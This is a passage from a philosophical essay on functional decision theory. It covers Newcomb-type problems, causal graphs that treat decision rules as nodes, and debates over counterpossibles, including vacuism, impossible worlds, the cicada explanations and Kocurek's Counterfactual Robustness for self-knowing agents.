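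It seems obvious that she should buy the coin, but a follower of CDT refuses it. If her credence that Death is in Damascus is *q*, she values going to Aleppo at 1,000*q* dollars and staying at 1,000(1 − *q*). One of these is always at least 500, and the coin is worth only 500 − 1 = 499. In the graph of a follower of FDT, Death's location depends on the output of her decision function. She values both staying and going at zero, since Death would be there in either case, so she buys the coin. This case supports FDT better than Newcomb's problem does, although Levinstein and Soares allow that some other version of CDT might also recommend the coin.

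Levinstein and Soares admit that FDT lacks a theory of counterlogicals and a theory of functional similarity, the latter for predictors who run a decent approximation of the agent rather than an exact model. They think FDT cannot succeed without both, unless someone finds another way to specify it. In the meantime, they assume that it is clear what the dependency hypotheses should be in the cases they discuss.

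Functional decision theory lacks a theory of similarity between functions, which is easy to overlook in Newcomb's problem because the graph has a node for the predictor's accuracy. That node treats the predictor's errors as random faults, like a calculator misprinting a sum. But a predictor with a slightly wrong model of the agent computes a different function, perhaps without error, and that function's output is also a mathematical fact. The 1% chance of error is then the agent's credence that the two functions have different outputs. Her graph needs an arrow from one logical node to the other, and the equation doesn't determine whether to draw it.

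### Exact copies and imperfect ones

This difficulty disappears when two agents are exact copies. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each knows that the other reasons exactly as she does. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation in place of a full box. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

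A follower of CDT intervenes only on her own act, which does not change her twin's act, so she defects by the same dominance argument as in Newcomb's problem. Her twin reasons in the same way, and each gets 1,000 dollars. In the FDT graph, a single node for the output of their shared function has an arrow to each act. An FDT agent gets 1,000,000 dollars if she sets this node to "cooperate", because both then cooperate, and 1,000 dollars if she sets it to "defect", because both then defect. She cooperates purely for her own benefit.

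Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, had earlier tried a graph of this kind as a way to formalise updateless decision theory. They used smaller payoffs: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when only one player defects. They then asked about an opponent who does whatever the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The graph they wanted has two arrows into the opponent's act, one from the agent's algorithm and one from a source of randomness. With that graph, the agent's options are worth:

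- cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
- defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

She should still cooperate, and would defect only if the opponent matched her less than 75% of the time. The arithmetic is easy once she has the graph, but she could not build the graph just by searching the world for copies of her own program, because this opponent is not a copy.

Even finding the copies may be hard. A detailed model of the world would describe molecules rather than algorithms, so the agent would have to recognise which molecules are computing her function. The opponent's program might be written in an unfamiliar language, or someone might have disguised it. Other agents might act on rough guesses about her without running anything like her program. Soares and Fallenstein thought CDT had a milder version of this problem, because an act is also a pattern in transistors or neurons, and someone has to decide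 where in the physical model it begins and ends.

Their version of the theory assumes it is given the graph, the node for the agent's algorithm and a method for carrying a change from that node to the rest of the graph, and they judged it unsatisfactory for this reason. They also noticed, as Drescher had, that an agent who could work out how her choice affects every other algorithm would no longer need a graph, and then turned to a method based on formal proofs.

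### The decision rule as a node

FDT's advice could differ from CDT's because FDT's followers intervene further back than the act, or because they intervene on a logical fact. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) provides a way to tell which. In a mechanised causal graph, each ordinary variable has an extra node attached, called its mechanism, that determines how the variable responds to its causes. A decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule, which specifies what she does in each situation.

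In functional decision theory's graph of Newcomb's problem, a node for the agent's decision rule replaces the vaguer node for her predisposition. This node has one arrow to her decision and another to the mechanism behind the forecast, because the way the predictor forecasts depends on the rule she follows. If *D* is her decision and *D̃* is her decision rule, a CDT agent maximises E(*U* | do(*D* = *d*), Obs) and an FDT agent maximises E(*U* | do(*D̃* = *d̃*)).

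An agent can intervene on her decision rule in a purely physical graph too. MacDermott and colleagues call this updateless CDT, and it lies between the two familiar theories:

| Theory | Node for the intervention | Arrows in the graph | Newcomb's problem | Dilemma between copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Decision | Physical | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateless CDT | Decision rule | Physical | One box | Defect |
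| FDT | Decision rule | Logical and physical | One box | Cooperate |

The middle row poses a difficulty for the usual argument for FDT. An agent who intervenes on her rule takes one box even if her causal graph has no logical nodes, because her rule is a physical feature of her that influenced the forecast. Newcomb's problem is therefore a reason to choose rules rather than acts, but it is not evidence that anyone needs to suppose a mathematical fact to be different.

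The physical and logical graphs differ in the dilemma between copies. MacDermott and colleagues imagine two players whose policies come from the same source code, which a computer compiles once for each of them. On a physical reading, intervening on the agent's policy changes what the code compiled to for her but leaves her twin's policy unchanged. On a logical reading, it changes what the code compiles to everywhere, so her graph has an arrow from her policy to her twin's. MacDermott and colleagues draw the arrow this way because they take the agent's point of view. Her twin could equally draw it the other way, but a graph with both arrows would contain a loop.

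A defender of physical graphs could intervene further back, on the shared source code. Both players would then cooperate, and the intervention supposes nothing impossible, since somebody could have written different code. But this only works when the copies have a common origin. It would fail for the two calculators built by humans and aliens, so the need for logical arrows depends on cases like that one.

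### Learning which way the arrows run

MacDermott and colleagues also ask how an agent could find out what each theory requires her to know. A follower of EDT can watch similar people facing the same problem and record what they chose and what they got. A follower of CDT can run an experiment that assigns acts to people at random, as long as the predictor can't foresee the assignments. A follower of updateless CDT can assign decision rules at random. But nobody has described an experiment, even an impractical one, that would reveal the effects of a logical intervention. MacDermott and colleagues call this FDT's epistemic problem. Yudkowsky and Soares had already called it perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

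For physical causes, researchers can often learn something about the arrows without any experiment. Suppose that it rains on random days and a sprinkler runs on its own random timer. Over many days, rain and the sprinkler are independent. Among days when the pavement is wet, however, they are correlated, because if the sprinkler was off it must have rained. This pattern fits a graph with arrows from both to the pavement. If the pavement were instead a common cause of rain and the sprinkler, they would normally be correlated overall and independent once the pavement's state was known. Computer programs apply such tests to large sets of variables. The method basically works, but Kim and Lee (2026), in *Don't Test What You Can Deduce*, note that the tests often miss real dependences when they have to take many variables into account, and that one mistake leads to others. They propose deducing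 some results from others instead of testing everything.

The same tests cannot detect logical arrows, because they only work on quantities that vary. The product of 123 and 456 is always 56,088, and a quantity that never changes is statistically independent of everything else. Data on calculators would vary, since broken ones can display different answers, but the data would only be evidence about calculators.

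Some formal work from 2025 and 2026 comes close to the problem. *Temporal Causal Models as a Model of Computation* (2026) applies causal models to the individual steps of a computation, so one can ask whether the output would have been the same if a particular bit had flipped at a particular moment. Running the remaining steps from the altered state gives a definite answer. But a flipped bit is a physical event in one machine, like the cosmic ray that strikes a calculator. Another machine running the same program would be unaffected, so these interventions do not link copies of the program to one another.

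*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes learning agents that consider hypotheses of functional similarity, in which other agents choose partly or entirely as they do. An agent that recognises an exact copy of itself in a Prisoner's Dilemma can conclude that cooperating leads to a better outcome. This is progress on the theory of similarity that FDT lacks, since the agent could learn from experience that another system resembles it. But it learns only that its choices and the copy's are correlated. That is enough for a follower of EDT, while a follower of FDT must also know which correlations would survive an intervention on her output.

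*Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) defines causation in any model that already includes counterfactuals, whether or not it has a causal graph. If someone had a satisfactory theory of counterlogicals, this definition might turn it into a theory of logical causes. Followers of FDT need to start with the logical causes, because they use the graph's arrows to work out the counterlogicals.

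The most direct attempt to construct the graph is a forum post, *Operationalizing FDT*. It proposes testing for independence among an agent's credences about mathematical facts, since the credences can vary even though the facts do not. An agent who already knows the facts would have to return to a state in which she did not know them. The procedure also starts with an intuitive guess at the graph, which the agent revises when her credences do not fit it.

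## If 13 were not prime: counterfactuals about mathematics

An agent with a complete graph can carry out the calculation in FDT's equation, but the result can guide her only if some counterlogicals are true and others false. In Newcomb's problem, it must be true that the opaque box would very probably be empty if her function returned "two boxes", and false that it would very probably be full. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), doubts that FDT can meet this requirement. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and asked for major revisions, partly because it explains so little about how to suppose something impossible.

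### Schwarz's objection

Mathematicians suppose impossible things whenever they use reductio ad absurdum, which proves a statement by deriving a contradiction from its denial. For example, if there were a largest prime, we could multiply all the primes together and add 1. Dividing the result by any of those primes would leave a remainder of 1, so none of them would be a factor of it. The result would therefore be a new prime, larger than the largest prime. Mathematicians accept that this contradiction would follow, and conclude that there is no largest prime.

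Schwarz infers that mathematicians accept "if A were so, B would be so" whenever they can derive B from A. This is a problem for FDT, because anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Suppose an agent's function in fact returns "one box", and she supposes that it returns "two boxes". If she keeps the mathematics that settles its real output, she can derive that it both returns "two boxes" and doesn't. From the first half of this contradiction, it follows that either the function returns "two boxes" or the opaque box contains a round square. The second half rules out the first option, so the box contains a round square. The same steps show that the box would be empty and that it would contain a million dollars, so she learns nothing about which option is better.

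Schwarz also asks what else the agent may hold fixed when she imagines her decision function returning a different output. Suppose the function returns one option in Newcomb's problem and another in some unrelated problem. If she can't hold the second output fixed while imagining a change in the first, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of choosing a different act in a different problem.

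As Schwarz makes clear, the main objection to FDT succeeds only if the theory's suppositions work like those in a reductio. A functional decision theorist can reply that they work differently, but must then explain how. Philosophers have proposed several explanations, mostly without decision theory in mind.

### Why every counterpossible might be true

The usual account of counterfactuals comes from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. A possible world is a complete way that things could have been. "If A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in the worlds where A holds that are most similar to the actual world in the respects that matter. If A is impossible, it holds in no possible world, so the counterfactual is vacuously true, just as "every unicorn is gentle" is true because there are no unicorns. This view is called vacuism. If my decision function in fact returns "one box", vacuism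 implies that "if my decision function returned 'two boxes', the opaque box would be full" is true, and that the same sentence with "empty" in place of "full" is also true.

Lewis also had an argument that does not mention worlds. Timothy Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, reconstructs it from two principles:

- If A were so, A would be so.
- If B would be so if A were, and C follows logically from B, then C would be so if A were.

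Two principles together imply that every counterlogical, a counterfactual whose antecedent is a contradiction, is true. The first is that if A were true, A would be true. The second is that if B would be true if A were, and B logically implies C, then C would also be true if A were. A contradiction logically implies everything, so when A is a contradiction, any C would be true if A were. Anyone who wants some counterlogicals to be false must give up one of the principles. The first seems undeniable, and people rely on the second whenever they work out the consequences of a supposition.

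Williamson's best evidence is the same kind of proof that Schwarz uses. In a slightly different version, *p* is the supposed largest prime and the new number is *p*! + 1, where *p*! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to *p*. If *p* were the largest prime, this number would be prime, since no prime would divide it. It would also be composite, since it is larger than *p*. Someone explaining the proof could sensibly say, "If *p* were the largest prime, *p*! + 1 would be both prime and composite." A theory that lets logical consequences fail in impossible situations could make that statement false.

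Williamson argues that vacuously true statements can be informative. Someone who wonders whether Plato was Socrates might hear from a trusted friend that if Plato had been Socrates, 2 + 2 would have been 5. Since 2 + 2 could not have been 5, the listener can infer that Plato could not have been Socrates. This is a fair correction to critics who call vacuism trivial, but it does not help an agent decide. An agent told that 2 + 2 would be 5 if her function returned "two boxes" would learn that she will take one box, but not whether that is the better choice.

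Vacuism can produce an impossibly high value in Levinstein and Soares's formula, which weights outcomes by the agent's credences in counterfactuals. Suppose the agent accepts vacuism and has worked out that she will take one box. She then has credence 1 that if her function returned "two boxes", the opaque box would be full, and also credence 1 that it would be empty. Her value for taking both boxes is 1 × 1,001,000 + 1 × 1,000 = 1,002,000 dollars, which is more than anyone can win in Newcomb's problem. FDT therefore can't be a theory about counterfactuals as vacuists understand them.

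### Impossible worlds

Critics of vacuism usually begin with examples. The best known, from Daniel Nolan, involves the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. This is impossible. Most people think it false that if Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America at the time would have cared, and true that they would not have, since they would not have heard of it.

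Nolan (1997) argues in *Impossible Worlds* that people reason well about impossibilities in serious work too. Set theorists disagree about certain axioms, and if mathematical truths are necessary, at least one side believes something impossible. Yet each side can work out what would be true if the other were right. Nolan does not rely on reductio proofs here. He thinks a good reductio differs from a jumble of irrelevant steps only because its steps are obviously valid. He can therefore accept Schwarz's description of such proofs while denying that all reasoning about impossibilities works that way.

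To make room for false counterpossibles, Nolan and others add impossible worlds to the possible ones. *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) sets out a simple version. Each impossible world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence directly, so a sentence can be true there while its logical consequences are false. For each supposition A, a relation picks out the worlds where A holds and other things are equal. "If A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in all of them. When A is possible, the relation must pick out only possible worlds, so everyday counterfactuals keep their usual logic, and the second principle in Lewis's argument fails only for impossible suppositions.

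Berto and colleagues appeal to context to explain the largest-prime example. Someone giving a proof holds ordinary arithmetic fixed, so in that context it is true that if *p* were the largest prime, *p*! + 1 would be both prime and composite. Other contexts hold less fixed. Suppose someone is asked for 5 + 7 and answers 11. It seems true that she would still have been wrong if 5 + 7 were 13. Williamson replies that if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more steps 0 would be 1, so someone with no right answers would have one. Berto and colleagues answer that this argument needs to hold fixed many facts about subtraction, while the judgment that she would still be wrong needs only the question, her answer and the fact that 11 is not 13. *Against Vacuism* similarly traces vacuism to a failure to drop background assumptions when we suppose something impossible.

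Williamson finds the appeal to context too convenient, because it could block almost any deductive argument. He also points out that the conclusion about *p*! + 1 makes the supposition look so hopeless that it should push listeners into a context where arithmetic is no longer fixed, yet the proof remains compelling.

He explains the Hobbes example differently. On his account, people imagine Hobbes at his desk, judge that the children would not have cared, and reject the opposite counterfactual because the two seem incompatible. This habit is reliable only when the supposition is possible. Berto and colleagues reply that "if it were raining and not raining, it would be Tuesday" and "if it were raining and not raining, it would not be Tuesday" both seem false. Someone who rejects both cannot have rejected each one because they had already accepted the other.

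McLoone, Grützner and Stuart (2022), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, asked 86 biologists about two counterpossibles. The biologists consistently judged one true and the other false, and explained their answers by the mathematical relationship between the two halves of the sentence. Whether they thought the if-clause was possible made no difference to their judgments. This shows how trained people use such sentences, though Williamson could say that they share the misfiring habit. Torza (2026) defends vacuism by weakening an assumption about how people evaluate pairs of inconsistent statements. He therefore doesn't have to concede that people must go wrong when they evaluate a counterfactual by supposing an impossible if-clause. His view is no more useful to FDT than Williamson's, because it still makes every counterpossible true.

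### Which impossible world is closest?

Impossible worlds allow FDT's counterfactuals to be false, but they do not make the ones FDT needs true. Consider the impossible worlds where the agent's function returns "two boxes", and suppose the opaque box is actually full. In some of these worlds the box is still full, so they match ours in what is physically in the room. In others the box is empty, so they match ours in how forecasts are related to functions. FDT needs the match between forecasts and functions to count for more than the match in the room's contents.

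Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno proposed ranking impossible worlds partly by how many of their sentences conflict with the facts the context holds fixed. Williamson objects that counting is unlikely to give a useful measure when each world contains infinitely many sentences. Berto and colleagues leave the choice to context, which is reasonable for a theory of conversation. But followers of FDT and CDT can be in the same conversation, looking at the same boxes, and still disagree about what to hold fixed.

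Another difficulty is whether we can swap two names for the same thing in a counterfactual. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both the planet Venus, so a rocket that would have hit Hesperus would have hit Phosphorus. Williamson thinks we may make such swaps in any ordinary counterfactual. Berto and colleagues deny that this is always allowed when the supposition is impossible. FDT needs some of these swaps. If the predictor runs an exact simulation, "the function I compute" and "the function the simulation computes" are two names for one function, and the agent has to infer that if the first returned "two boxes", so would the second. This inference is not valid in Berto and colleagues' system, because in some impossible worlds the first returns "two boxes" and the second does not.

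Unlimited swapping would be worse. If the agent's function actually returns one-boxing, then "the output of my function" and "one-boxing" also name the same thing, and swapping them would let her conclude that if her function's output were two-boxing, one-boxing would be two-boxing. FDT therefore has to allow the first swap and forbid this one, and impossible worlds alone do not explain why.

Matthias Jenny derives a ranking of "worlds" by closeness from one area of mathematics, the theory of which problems an algorithm can solve. No program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program, whether it eventually halts. But mathematicians have worked out what a program could do if it could look up the answers. It could determine which formulas of elementary logic are provable, for example, but not which sentences of arithmetic are true. So we can say what else would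 be solvable if the halting problem were, and Jenny shows that his ranking gives the right results for such counterfactuals.

This example is the most encouraging for FDT, since it concerns computation and nobody has to guess which worlds are close. But Jenny's ordering compares problems with infinitely many cases. The output of one function on one input is a single fact that a program can print, so looking up another such fact adds nothing to what programs can compute. An agent therefore cannot use the ordering to determine whether the predictor's output depends on her own.

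The amount of detail in the supposition matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) quotes the philosopher Hartry Field's view that nothing sensible can be said about how things would be if there were no number 17. The supposition doesn't indicate what other mathematics to put in its place. Field contrasts this with supposing that the axiom of choice, a disputed principle of set theory, is false, because mathematicians know a good deal about what would fail without that axiom. "My function returned 'two boxes'" seems closer to the supposition about 17, because it specifies an output but not the mathematics that would produce it.

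### Cicadas and the factors of 13

The method most similar to FDT's comes from work on explanation in science. Some North American cicadas have 13-year life cycles and others have 17-year cycles. A popular explanation is that these lengths help them avoid predators that also have regular cycles. A cicada with a 14-year cycle would coincide with predators whose cycles last 1, 2, 7 or 14 years, while one with a 13-year cycle coincides only with those whose cycles last 1 or 13. Ecological conditions restrict the cicadas' cycles to between 12 and 18 years, and 13 and 17 are the only primes in that range.

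Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017), in *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, want to extend to such cases a familiar idea about causal explanation, that a cause explains an effect because the effect would not have happened without it. If the fact that 13 is prime helps to explain the 13-year cycle, some counterfactuals about 13 should be true and others false. They discuss these, among others:

| If… | …the cicadas would not have 13-year cycles |
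|---|---|
| 13 also had the factors 2 and 6 | True |
| 12 also had the factors 5 and 7 | False |
| 13 also had the factors 19 and 23 | False |

They do not try to prove these verdicts. They assume them, and ask what one would have to hold fixed to get them.

Holding all of arithmetic fixed leads to Schwarz's problem. If 2 × 6 were 13 and also 12, then 13 would be 12, and contradictions would spread. Baron and colleagues reply that this holds too much fixed. Someone who wonders what would have happened if John had worn his blue jacket does not keep fixed that he wore the green one and conclude that blue is green. Similarly, they propose changing the factors of 13, checking for a contradiction, giving up some of the surrounding arithmetic if there is one, and repeating until as much arithmetic as possible remains without a contradiction. If there are several ways to do this, the choice depends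 on one's interests.

The first counterfactual replaces multiplication with a function called multiplication\*, which has the same outputs except that it takes 2 and 6 to 13 instead of 12. A function can pair inputs with outputs in any way, as long as each input gets only one output, so multiplication\* exists.

To extend the change to cicadas, Baron and colleagues hold fixed what they call a morphism, a structure-preserving correspondence between numbers and the years of a cicada's life. Since 13 is now divisible by 2 and 6, so is a period of 13 years. Cicadas with 13-year cycles would then coincide with predators that have two-year or six-year cycles, and evolution would not favour that length. The second counterfactual comes out false because new factors for 12 only make a 12-year cycle worse. The third comes out false because predators with 19-year or 23-year cycles are outside the ecological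 limits.

Numbers correspond to many things besides the years in a cicada's life cycle. If a change in arithmetic turned the inverse-square law of gravity into an inverse-cube law, there would be no galaxies and no cicadas. Baron and colleagues therefore keep only the correspondence with the life-cycle years and allow the others to fail. They leave the general justification for this choice to whoever wants to defend the counterfactuals.

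Baron and colleagues also do not try to remove every contradiction from arithmetic. They ignore those that have no bearing on the question, just as people who ask what would have happened if Suzy had not thrown a rock do not work out how her arm could have swung without releasing it.

Finally, they represent the explanation as a causal graph. Each node stands for a statement and takes the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A node with arrows into it takes the lowest value among the nodes they come from. The part of the graph about 13 and 17 contains this equation:

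*S* = min(*P*, *Q*, *R*)

*P* and *Q* represent the claims that 13 and 17 are prime, *R* the claim that a prime has no factor above 1 in common with any other number (true of the smaller numbers that matter here), and *S* the claim that 13 and 17 have no such factor in common with 2 or 3. All four nodes have the value 1. When Baron and colleagues intervene to set *S* to 0, the node for the cicadas' 13- and 17-year cycles also changes to 0. Removing the predator with a two-year cycle would change that node too, and the two interventions work the same way in the graph.

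After the intervention, *P*, *Q* and *R* still have the value 1. In the altered graph, 13 is prime and primes share no factors with other numbers, but 13 or 17 shares a factor with 2 or 3. This contradiction is harmless because the intervention deleted the equation that connected these statements. FDT confines contradictions in the same way. When an agent sets the output of her function to "two boxes", she leaves unchanged all the mathematics that makes it "one box".

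### The cicada method in Newcomb's problem

The method gives a good answer to Schwarz when applied to a decision function. The agent replaces her function with one that returns "two boxes" in Newcomb's problem and agrees with the original everywhere else. This function exists, just as multiplication\* does, so she can keep her outputs in other problems, and nothing implies that the box contains a round square. She then holds fixed the correspondence between the function and the systems that compute it. If these include both her brain and the predictor's model, then in the counterfactual she takes both boxes, the model predicts this, and the opaque box is very probably empty.

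She could instead hold fixed only the correspondence with her own brain. The forecast would then stay the same, and she would get the causal theorist's answer. Baron and colleagues can choose which correspondences to keep because they already know which counterfactuals about cicadas they want to be true, but the two sides in Newcomb's problem disagree about which counterfactuals are true.

The mathematical facts left upstream of the intervention can also matter. Suppose the predictor works out what the agent will do from her decision rule and the payoffs, without running a copy of her. If the graph has an arrow to the forecast from the rule rather than from the output, setting the output to "two boxes" leaves the forecast at "one box". The agent's choice then depends on how she keeps the contradiction from spreading.

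### Kasirzadeh's objections

Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations*, argues that the change to 13 is much less contained than Baron and colleagues suggest. Multiplication\* still takes 2 and 3 to 6, 2 and 2 to 4, and 4 and 3 to 12. So there are two ways to multiply 2, 2 and 3:

- 2 ×\* (2 ×\* 3) = 2 ×\* 6 = 13
- (2 ×\* 2) ×\* 3 = 4 ×\* 3 = 12

Multiplication\* is a consistent function, but its result depends on how the factors are grouped. The same factors give 12 with one bracketing and 13 with another, which is not the contradiction Kasirzadeh takes it to be. The example does refute Baron and colleagues' claim that multiplication\* preserves the theorems of arithmetic except those about the factors of 13. Under multiplication\*, grouping makes a difference, and 2 × 6 is not two more than 2 × 5. Kasirzadeh adds that some numbers above 1 no longer have a unique prime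 factorization, so a theorem on which much of number theory rests also fails.

Kasirzadeh also asks why anyone should choose to give 13 two new factors. The number could instead fail to be prime by having 1 as its only factor, so that it was not divisible even by itself. This seems a smaller change, and it would make a 13-year cycle an even better defence against predators. The counterfactual "if 13 were not prime, the cicadas would not have 13-year cycles" would then be false. She suspects that Baron and colleagues chose multiplication\* because it gives the verdict they wanted.

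The 2017 paper already contains part of their answer. The counterfactual in the table specifies the factors 2 and 6, so a world in which 13 has only the factor 1 is irrelevant. They also let one's interests decide between equally conservative changes, and they never promised to remove contradictions that don't affect the cicadas. In a 2020 paper, they proposed holding fixed the general "upstream" principles on which a mathematical fact depends, while letting its "downstream" consequences vary. Kasirzadeh replies that her example uses only 2, 3, 4, 12 and 13, and that the first three come before 13 in any construction of the numbers.

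These answers defend the detailed counterfactual better than the general one. "My function returned 'two boxes'" has the same weakness as "13 were not prime", because it does not describe the change that would make it true. One entry in a list of inputs and outputs can change while the rest stay the same. But an agent who follows FDT computes her output by a rule, and a changed output conflicts with that rule just as multiplication\* conflicts with the rules for multiplying.

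Others doubt the whole approach. Tump (2021), in *Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation*, objects that after such a change the counterfactual is no longer about the natural numbers. *There Are No Mathematical Explanations* (2022) argues that extending the counterfactual theory to mathematics always violates some of the theory's core commitments. Kasirzadeh accepts mathematical explanations but thinks counterfactuals add nothing to them. We can vary whether Suzy throws a rock and learn from the results, but we have no comparable way to explore a world in which 13 is composite. An FDT agent faces the same problem when she asks what would follow if her decision function had a different output.

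### Grounding

Some philosophers would justify the arrows in such graphs by appealing to grounding, where one fact holds in virtue of another without being caused by it. For example, a set exists in virtue of its members, and not the other way round. Alexander Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024) lists Jonathan Schaffer and Alastair Wilson among those who extend causal models with nodes for facts that could not have been otherwise. To suppose that such a fact is different, one intervenes on its node in the usual way.

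The graph for FDT is already a model of this sort. If two computers display the same answer in virtue of one mathematical fact, then intervening on that fact changes both displays, and if the agent's function returns "two boxes", the opaque box is very probably empty. Grounding would also explain why the arrows run from the function to the machines and not the other way.

But it is doubtful that physical facts hold in virtue of mathematical ones. Baron and colleagues mention Field's distinction between moderate platonism and "heavy duty platonism". Moderate platonists think that numbers exist, but that their relations to physical things derive from relations among the physical things alone. According to heavy duty platonists, the link between numbers and physical things has no further explanation. On the moderate view, a computer displays what it does because of its circuits, and the function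 only describes the pattern, so the arrow from the function to the computer would need some other justification.

Arrows between mathematical facts are no easier to draw, and the proofs that mathematicians find explanatory may not show where they go. These proofs could guide us if they explained a theorem by revealing what it holds in virtue of, but Lange (2025), in *Explanatory Proofs and Grounding in Mathematics*, denies that their explanatory power comes from this. If Lange is right, an agent could understand why two programs agree and still not know which arrow to draw between their outputs.

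### Changing what the words mean

Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak avoid impossible facts by treating a counterlogical as a supposition about how to interpret the words in it. Someone who says there would be nine planets if Pluto were still one is using "planet" in its older sense, not imagining a change in the solar system. Similarly, a classical logician can use "not" as a rival logic's supporters do to work out what would follow if that logic were correct. Kocurek reports that this approach yields the same logic for simple counterfactuals as impossible worlds do, without requiring anyone to believe in such worlds.

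Baron and colleagues anticipated and rejected a suggestion of this kind. Mathematicians have asked what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true, and what would follow if it were false. One of these suppositions is impossible, but the mathematicians did not know which. It is therefore hard to believe that they were talking about the hypothesis in one case and about the meaning of a phrase in the other. Kocurek and Jerzak's view is more subtle than the one Baron and colleagues criticise, because it holds that the speaker uses her words in a new way rather than talking about them. Still, mathematicians who asked both questions would be surprised to learn that they had changed what they meant.

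To evaluate a counterlogical, Kocurek considers pairs, each made up of an interpretation and a possible world in which the supposition is true under that interpretation. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can interpret "my decision function" as referring to some other function that returns "two boxes". She can pair this interpretation with a possible world in which she and the predictor's model both compute that function, and there the opaque box is very probably empty. But she can also pair it with the actual world, where the box contains the million. The supposition is true in that pair as well, even though only the meaning of "my decision function" has changed.

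Kocurek accepts that only some reinterpretations are reasonable and that context determines which. He also argues that most human agents could follow a version of FDT without any counterpossibles, and suggests that artificial agents might learn from experience which graphs or rankings of worlds give them the most utility. In repeated Newcomb problems, this learning would probably favour graphs with an arrow from the function to the forecast, though causal decision theorists would again object that such problems reward irrationality. Kocurek says that an account of how agents should assess the probability of a counterpossible would be more satisfying.

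## An agent that knows its own program

Counterpossibles are a problem for FDT only if its followers have to use them. Kocurek's claim that most human agents could do without them rests on an ambiguity in the phrase "my decision function". Suppose someone has eight coins in her pocket. The number eight could not have been odd, but the number of coins in her pocket could have been odd, since she might have had seven. Philosophers call "eight" a rigid term because it picks out the same thing in every possible world. "The number of coins in her pocket" is non-rigid because it picks out eight in some worlds and seven in others.

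"My decision function" can be read rigidly or non-rigidly. On the rigid reading, it names the particular mathematical function that the agent actually computes, which could not have returned anything else. On the non-rigid reading, it refers to whichever function she computes in the world she is imagining. "My decision function returns 'two boxes'" is then contingent, because she might have been someone who decides differently. Levinstein and Soares accept that FDT, as they formulate it, concerns a particular function and therefore needs counterlogicals.

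### A person and a program

A person who faces Newcomb's problem may never have studied how she makes decisions. She may think she computes either *f*, which returns "one box", or *g*, which returns "two boxes", but not know which. When she supposes that her function returns "two boxes", she imagines a world in which she computes *g*. The predictor in that world studied someone who computes *g*, so it very probably left the opaque box empty. She therefore values the two options exactly as a follower of FDT does, without supposing anything impossible.

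Now consider a computer program that has read its own source code. It knows that it computes *f*, but it has not yet worked out what *f* returns. If *f* in fact returns "one box", there is no possible world in which *f* returns "two boxes". The program can still entertain the supposition, because it does not yet know that it is impossible. (It could also try to prove theorems about what *f* returns, which causes problems of its own.)

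Schwarz does not see why either agent needs the impossible supposition. He suggests an agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". Some possible agents do choose A. They may not follow FDT, but Schwarz doubts this matters. He observes that Yudkowsky and Soares assume an agent who follows FDT is certain that she does, and holds this fixed whatever she supposes. He guesses they have a reason for this assumption, but they do not give one.

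Kocurek turns this assumption into a precise principle. Let δ be the function that the agent actually computes, and let δ̂ stand for whichever function she computes in the world she is imagining. Write P(*X* ‖ *Y*) for her probability for *X* on the supposition that *Y*. The principle, which Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness, is:

P(δ̂ = δ ‖ δ̂ returns *a*) = P(δ̂ = δ ‖ δ returns *a*) = 1

In other words, however she phrases the supposition that her function returns *a*, she remains certain that she would be computing δ, the function she actually computes. So if she supposes that her function, whichever it is, returns "two boxes", she concludes that δ does, and if she supposes that δ returns "two boxes", she concludes that her function does. She therefore draws the same conclusions from both readings.

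An agent who satisfies the principle can therefore suppose something possible and end up imagining something impossible. Kocurek notes that this violates Nolan's proposed condition that every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one.

Kocurek thinks people rarely satisfy Counterfactual Robustness, because they do not know which function they compute. He allows for exceptions, such as someone who has learned her decision procedure through years of therapy or a series of brain scans, or a decision theorist so convinced of a theory that she is certain she would follow it whatever it required. He finds the principle more plausible for artificial agents with access to their own source code, the kind of agent for which Soares and Fallenstein originally wanted such a theory.

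But reading its own source code does not commit a program to Counterfactual Robustness. Someone who knows she was born in Paris can still suppose she was born in Rome, and a program that knows it computes *f* can suppose that its developers wrote *g* instead. Counterfactual Robustness requires the program to keep assuming that it computes *f* even when it supposes a different output. Of Kocurek's examples, only the convinced decision theorist clearly does this.

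One possible reason to keep the function fixed is that a different kind of agent might differ in more than one choice. Suppose a bystander pays a million dollars to anyone who follows CDT. A follower of FDT who supposes "I am the kind of agent who takes both boxes" might picture herself as a follower of CDT, and count the bystander's million as a benefit of taking both. If she took both boxes for that reason, she would still not be following CDT, and the bystander would pay her nothing. Keeping her function fixed prevents this mistake. But she could also prevent it by supposing she computes a function that differs from her own in this one output, and otherwise reasons as she does.

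### The variant called FDT′

Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason for rejecting a similar proposal, FDT′, a variant of their theory in which the agent supposes that she runs a different function. A follower of FDT′ has a list of functions. She works out how well she would do if she computed each one instead of her actual function, and then copies the output of the best one. Her actual function, *d*, searches the list but is not on it.

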